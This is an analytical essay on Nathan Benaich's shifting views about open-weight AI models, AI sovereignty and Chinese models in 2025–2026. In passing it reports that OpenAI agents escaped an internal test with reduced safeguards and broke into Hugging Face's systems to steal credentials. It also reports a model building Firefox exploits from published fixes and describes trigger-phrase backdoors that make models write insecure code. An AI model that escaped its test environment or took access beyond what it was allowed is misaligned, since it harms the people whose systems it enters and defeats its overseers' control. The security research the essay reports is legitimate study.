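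A published security fix can help attackers, who can study it to work out what was wrong. Mozilla publishes the code of its fixes for the Firefox browser before the corrected version reaches users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested whether GLM-5.3 could turn these fixes into attacks without human experts. The model produced working attacks on all six Firefox versions that came out between 17 September and 26 October. In each case, visiting a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the user's computer. An attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

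Those figures don't reflect how much preparation helped the researchers, who spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and a realistic test environment. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported and Mozilla fixed. No provider's safeguards stopped the researchers at any point, though they had described the task as a security exercise. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether open models help attackers more than defenders overall.

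Closed models could already do this kind of work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview built 8 working attacks from 18 Firefox fixes, and another 8 from 21 fixes to Windows, whose source code is not public. So the marginal risk of GLM-5.3 comes from how many people can use this ability, since anyone can download the model, while Anthropic chose who could use Mythos Preview.

Defenders can download it too, and an attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed why they might need to. AI agents broke into part of the company's internal systems over a weekend and stole credentials. To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face first tried using leading closed models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands and the models could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security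 incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials and the attackers' data inside the company.

The attackers turned out to be OpenAI's own agents, which had reached the internet during an internal test with reduced safeguards. OpenAI had kept its weights private, but this did not prevent the attack. The incident is good evidence for Benaich's old point that closed development does not guarantee safety. It is weaker evidence against safeguards, and Hugging Face said that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

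Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that attackers already use agents without guardrails and that open source is the fastest way to give everyone the same capabilities for defence. Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, replied in The Next Web that this was overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. The objection is persuasive for organisations with few security staff. Hugging Face had engineers who could set up a large model during an emergency, but most hospitals have no such engineers.

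Benaich's own view in October 2026 is more balanced than the one in the 2024 essay. He writes that open cyber models "increase offensive capabilities while giving defenders access to tools they need". He thus concedes a risk that he and Chalmers had dismissed, but he does not propose limits on open weights. He wants the closed labs to make defensive tools reliably available to customers who protect real systems, and he predicts that American labs will launch such products within a year. If they do, investigators should face fewer refusals, but a company that uses a hosted tool will still have to send its attack logs to an outside provider.

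## Open models, Chinese developers and control over access to AI

In 2024 Benaich defended openness in general. His emphasis began to shift in early 2025, after DeepSeek released R1. By mid-2026 he was more concerned with which governments could cut off other countries' access to AI, and he was wary of the strongest open models because they were Chinese.

### "Openness is not a strategy"

In his 2025 essay *The cathedral and the bazaar*, Benaich wrote that "openness is not a strategy". The title comes from Eric Raymond's essay comparing software built by a closed group with software built by an open crowd. Benaich recalled advocating for open source and doubting that bigger models are always better. He then asked whether recent breakthroughs marked a tipping point for AI research and business, and called the answer "complicated".

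His firm's newsletter from the same period described DeepSeek's R1, which had just sent American technology shares tumbling, as an acceleration of an existing trend (Air Street Press, 2025). The newsletter had covered DeepSeek since December 2023, when the company's first language model beat Llama 2-70B. Air Street also expected cheaper AI to increase total use, so it saw no reason for investors to change their minds about NVIDIA.

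OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had trained R1 partly on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation. Air Street was sceptical, noting that OpenAI had presented no evidence, that its terms of service would be very hard to enforce, and that it had not been open about its own training data. If the accusation was true, Air Street thought it would slightly weaken the claim that R1 was cheap to make and would support the view that models "must become big before they can become smaller".

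This suggests one way to understand Benaich's remark about strategy. A developer can copy abilities cheaply only after someone has paid for the large model that first had them. Publishing weights spreads a model widely but doesn't fund the next one. The newsletter also asked why Europe, which also has talented researchers and limited money, had not produced a DeepSeek.

### How open weights spread a country's technology

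In State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics*, Benaich treats releasing an open model as a form of industrial policy. Developers abroad download a free model and build products on it. The tools they write and the fine-tuning recipes they share make it easier for the next developer to choose the same model. Computing infrastructure suppliers then have a reason to support it, and its conventions can become technical standards. The model's country of origin gains influence without having to sell anything through its own channels. Benaich thinks the important question is now whose open models will become "the world's second stack", the main alternative set of AI technology.

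Qwen's large share of new fine-tunes is good evidence that free models attract developers, but weaker evidence that developers stay with them, because Llama had the same advantages before Qwen overtook it. A developer can replace one downloaded model with another fairly easily, especially if the product needs little fine-tuning.

Open weights also give a country influence without much control. Beijing cannot withdraw a copy of Qwen from a German company's computers. A government has far more power over a closed model, because it can order the developer to stop serving customers.

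### Did American labs return to openness?

In October 2025 Benaich predicted that a major AI lab would resume open-sourcing frontier models to win over the Trump administration. The administration's AI Action Plan had already described open models as strategically valuable, and in August OpenAI had released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In October the start-up Reflection AI raised $2 billion as an American rival to DeepSeek.

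State of AI Report would count the strong version of the prediction as correct only if a major frontier lab released, or promised to release, an open model at or near the frontier and explicitly connected the decision to American competitiveness, access to policymakers or national AI strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss did not qualify because it came out before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier.

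The 2026 State of AI Report still counted the prediction as a hit, based on several developments rather than a single release. It lists Poolside's Laguna M.1 and S 2.1, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Reflection's commitment to open weights, and major labs' support for open-weight advocacy in the United States.

Most of these do not meet the standard. Benaich names only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as competitors at the frontier, so by his own account Poolside is not a major frontier lab. He is also an investor in Poolside, and he counted its release towards his own prediction. Reflection was committed to openness from the start, so it could not have returned to it. OpenAI supported the advocacy, which is not the same as releasing a frontier model.

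NVIDIA has the best claim to fulfilling the prediction, since it released a large model and published a letter linking open weights to American leadership. But in November every American open model scored at least 11 points below Moonshot's best model on Artificial Analysis' index. "Partial" would have been a more accurate grade, because American companies did start to describe openness as a national advantage, as Benaich expected, but none of the releases he lists came from a frontier lab.

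### The June directive and the case for sovereignty

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from using Anthropic's closed models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials acted on a claim that users could jailbreak Fable's safeguards and reach its hacking abilities. Anthropic disputed the claim as narrow and unproven. According to Benaich, Anthropic suspended both models for all users to comply with the ban, and announced on 1 July that it had restored access.

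A week after the order, Benaich responded in *Europe cannot rent its way to AI sovereignty*, an Air Street Press essay expanded from his remarks to a meeting of frontier lab leaders. He accepts that people should worry about how powerful AI is becoming and whether it could escape human control, but says they have neglected the risk of losing access to it. A European hospital might use an American model to triage scans, and a bank might use one to detect fraud. Both could lose access on the same afternoon because of a decision in Washington.

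He expects this dependence to become more dangerous as AI systems start to improve themselves. AI would then be an input to every other industry, and a country without a frontier model would lose control of that input. The gap would keep growing, so Europe could not plan to catch up in a decade.

Benaich doesn't think Europe can match American spending, and writes that "the goal is not parity, it is leverage". He argues that a country needs a credible model of its own, on its own soil, to make a cutoff in access "survivable rather than catastrophic". He wants governments to become demanding early customers for AI, companies to own models and computing power where it matters most, and universities to stop taking so much from the start-ups their researchers create. Air Street invests in European AI companies, so it would probably benefit from all three.

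These arguments are hard to combine. If a country's economy will soon depend on having the best AI, a good-enough model will not protect it for long. If a good-enough model is sufficient, Europe's position is less desperate, and some open models may already meet the need. A good-enough model seems more likely to suffice for hospitals and banks, whose tasks change slowly, than for companies that compete on research or software, which are more likely to need the best.

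The directive also creates a problem for Benaich's emphasis on location. He says the safest model is one that runs on a country's own terms and in its own jurisdiction. But Anthropic is an American company, and its American customers lost Fable too. A French company could withdraw a closed model in the same way, by choice or on its government's orders. Customers are protected from a sudden cutoff only if they have a copy they can run themselves. This is a strong argument for open weights, but Benaich doesn't make it in this essay.

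By October Benaich's position had become more practical. He writes that a domestic data centre does not give a country control over the models inside it, and that a credible alternative would need continued spending on researchers, computing power, energy and successive generations of models. He also says that Europe could use land with a power supply and data centre capacity as its bargaining chip, which is a more modest goal than building its own model.

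The sovereign AI programmes he tracks have pledged about $138 billion, though some have not yet bought anything. Many of these countries have turned to NVIDIA for chips, so they still depend on an American supplier. A ban on chip exports would do less immediate damage than the June directive, because chips already installed would keep working, but it would make the next generation of models harder to train.

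In 2025 Benaich predicted that "AI neutrality" would become a foreign policy doctrine among countries that couldn't build their own AI, and he later graded this a miss. After the June directive, the G7 instead discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to regain access to American models.

### Are Chinese open weights a "thornier" dependency?

Benaich discusses open models in a single sentence of the June essay. He says the alternatives are "either Chinese or not at the frontier", and that building European infrastructure on Chinese weights "trades one dependency for a thornier one".

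The first part doesn't fit his own standard. If a country needs only a credible model, being behind the frontier doesn't rule a model out. Open models from Mistral or Poolside might be good enough for many essential services, and Benaich himself argued this about Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 a month later.

He doesn't explain why the Chinese dependency would be thornier. *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026), an Indian opinion piece, argues the opposite. A company under US jurisdiction processes every query an Indian ministry sends to Claude or ChatGPT, whereas a ministry that runs a Chinese open-weight model on Indian hardware has a very different kind of dependency. The Chinese model might therefore be the more sovereign choice, despite India's tensions with China.

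The Indian argument is stronger when applied to the danger Benaich describes. A European hospital that had downloaded GLM-5.2 could have kept using it whatever Washington or Beijing decided, and could have kept its patients' data on its own machines. Neither would be true if the hospital used the model through a Chinese company's online service, which is usually easier.

Downloading a model's weights doesn't remove every dependency, most obviously the one on future versions. A downloaded model stays as it was while newer ones improve. Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has not settled how to balance openness against control. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for China to "encourage open source and openness", which some observers took as a decision to keep releasing weights. But in the same speech he called for security and "controllability",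 and Chinese rules on generative AI give development and security equal emphasis. That month China was also reportedly considering tighter export controls on models and weights, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*.

Hidden flaws are another possible reason for Benaich's worry. A developer could train a model to behave normally in tests but write insecure code when a particular phrase appears. Users can't rule this out by reading the weights, and their tests may never include the phrase. Benaich offers no evidence that a Chinese developer has done this. Customers of a closed model face the same risk and have fewer ways to investigate it, though they may have more trust in the developer or the courts that oversee it.

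The last dependency is on know-how. A European team can adapt Kimi or GLM to its own needs, but doing so won't teach it how to collect the training data, run thousands of chips together or recover when a large training run fails. If the releases stopped, the team would have a useful old model and little experience of building a new one. This is the best reason for Europe to train its own models, and it fits Benaich's October argument about paying for successive generations. It is compatible with using Chinese weights in the meantime, since a hospital can run a Chinese model while a European lab works on a replacement.

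### The dispute of July and August 2026

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and it came close enough to the best American models to alarm Washington. Forlini (2026) reported in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models to prevent a crippling cyberattack and protect the American lead.

On 24 July, 25 companies and other organisations responded with a letter, NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They wrote that open weights make AI cheaper, increase competition and let customers avoid depending on one provider. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they opposed "premature restrictions" and asked for more computing power and shared training resources for start-ups and researchers. The letter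 does not mention China, although a ban on Chinese models was the immediate issue.

OpenAI signed a later version. Anthropic didn't sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, which he called protectionist and ineffective. He was more concerned about chip exports, distillation and safety testing, and he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. Forlini was sceptical of everyone's motives. NVIDIA sells the chips that run open models, for example, and the coding company Replit wants cheaper models for its products.

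Neither Benaich nor Air Street is among the letter's 25 signatories. Black Forest Labs, an Air Street portfolio company, did sign, but an investor doesn't necessarily share its companies' political opinions. The letter's argument about dependence on one provider is similar to one in Benaich's 2024 essay, but that similarity doesn't show what he thought of the proposed ban.

A government can also discourage people from using a model without banning it. Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, predicted that the administration would see the advantage of creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open models. A company might avoid Kimi because its lawyers feared future sanctions, even if the model was still legal to use. David Sacks, who had worked on AI policy for President Trump, called it "completely unacceptable" to use regulatory uncertainty as a competitive weapon. Ball replied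 that he was describing a development he disliked and was not speaking for OpenAI. He thought the most capable open models were becoming too dangerous for governments to tolerate without a major advance in safety.

Ball's prediction suggests a better explanation of "thornier" than Benaich gives. A European company that runs Kimi on its own computers is safe from a technical cutoff, but if Washington sanctions Moonshot, the company may still lose American customers or partners, and it would then depend on both the American and Chinese governments.

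The main grievance behind the threat of sanctions was distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with Claude. It argued that this let Chinese labs get around export controls by copying abilities they lacked the chips to develop. Air Street Press reported the accusation in April without the scepticism it had shown towards OpenAI's complaint a year earlier, but did not make clear whether it agreed. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, called distillation stealing. The signatories of the industry letter considered it a normal technique and wanted targeted legal action against unlawful uses.

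Transformer points out that it is unclear how much of Kimi K3's ability came from distillation. If much of it did, American labs could slow the next Chinese open models by blocking suspicious accounts, and anyone who relied on those models would indirectly depend on American labs. Chip supply also limits Chinese developers. Zhipu trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips, but DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newer chips and that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.
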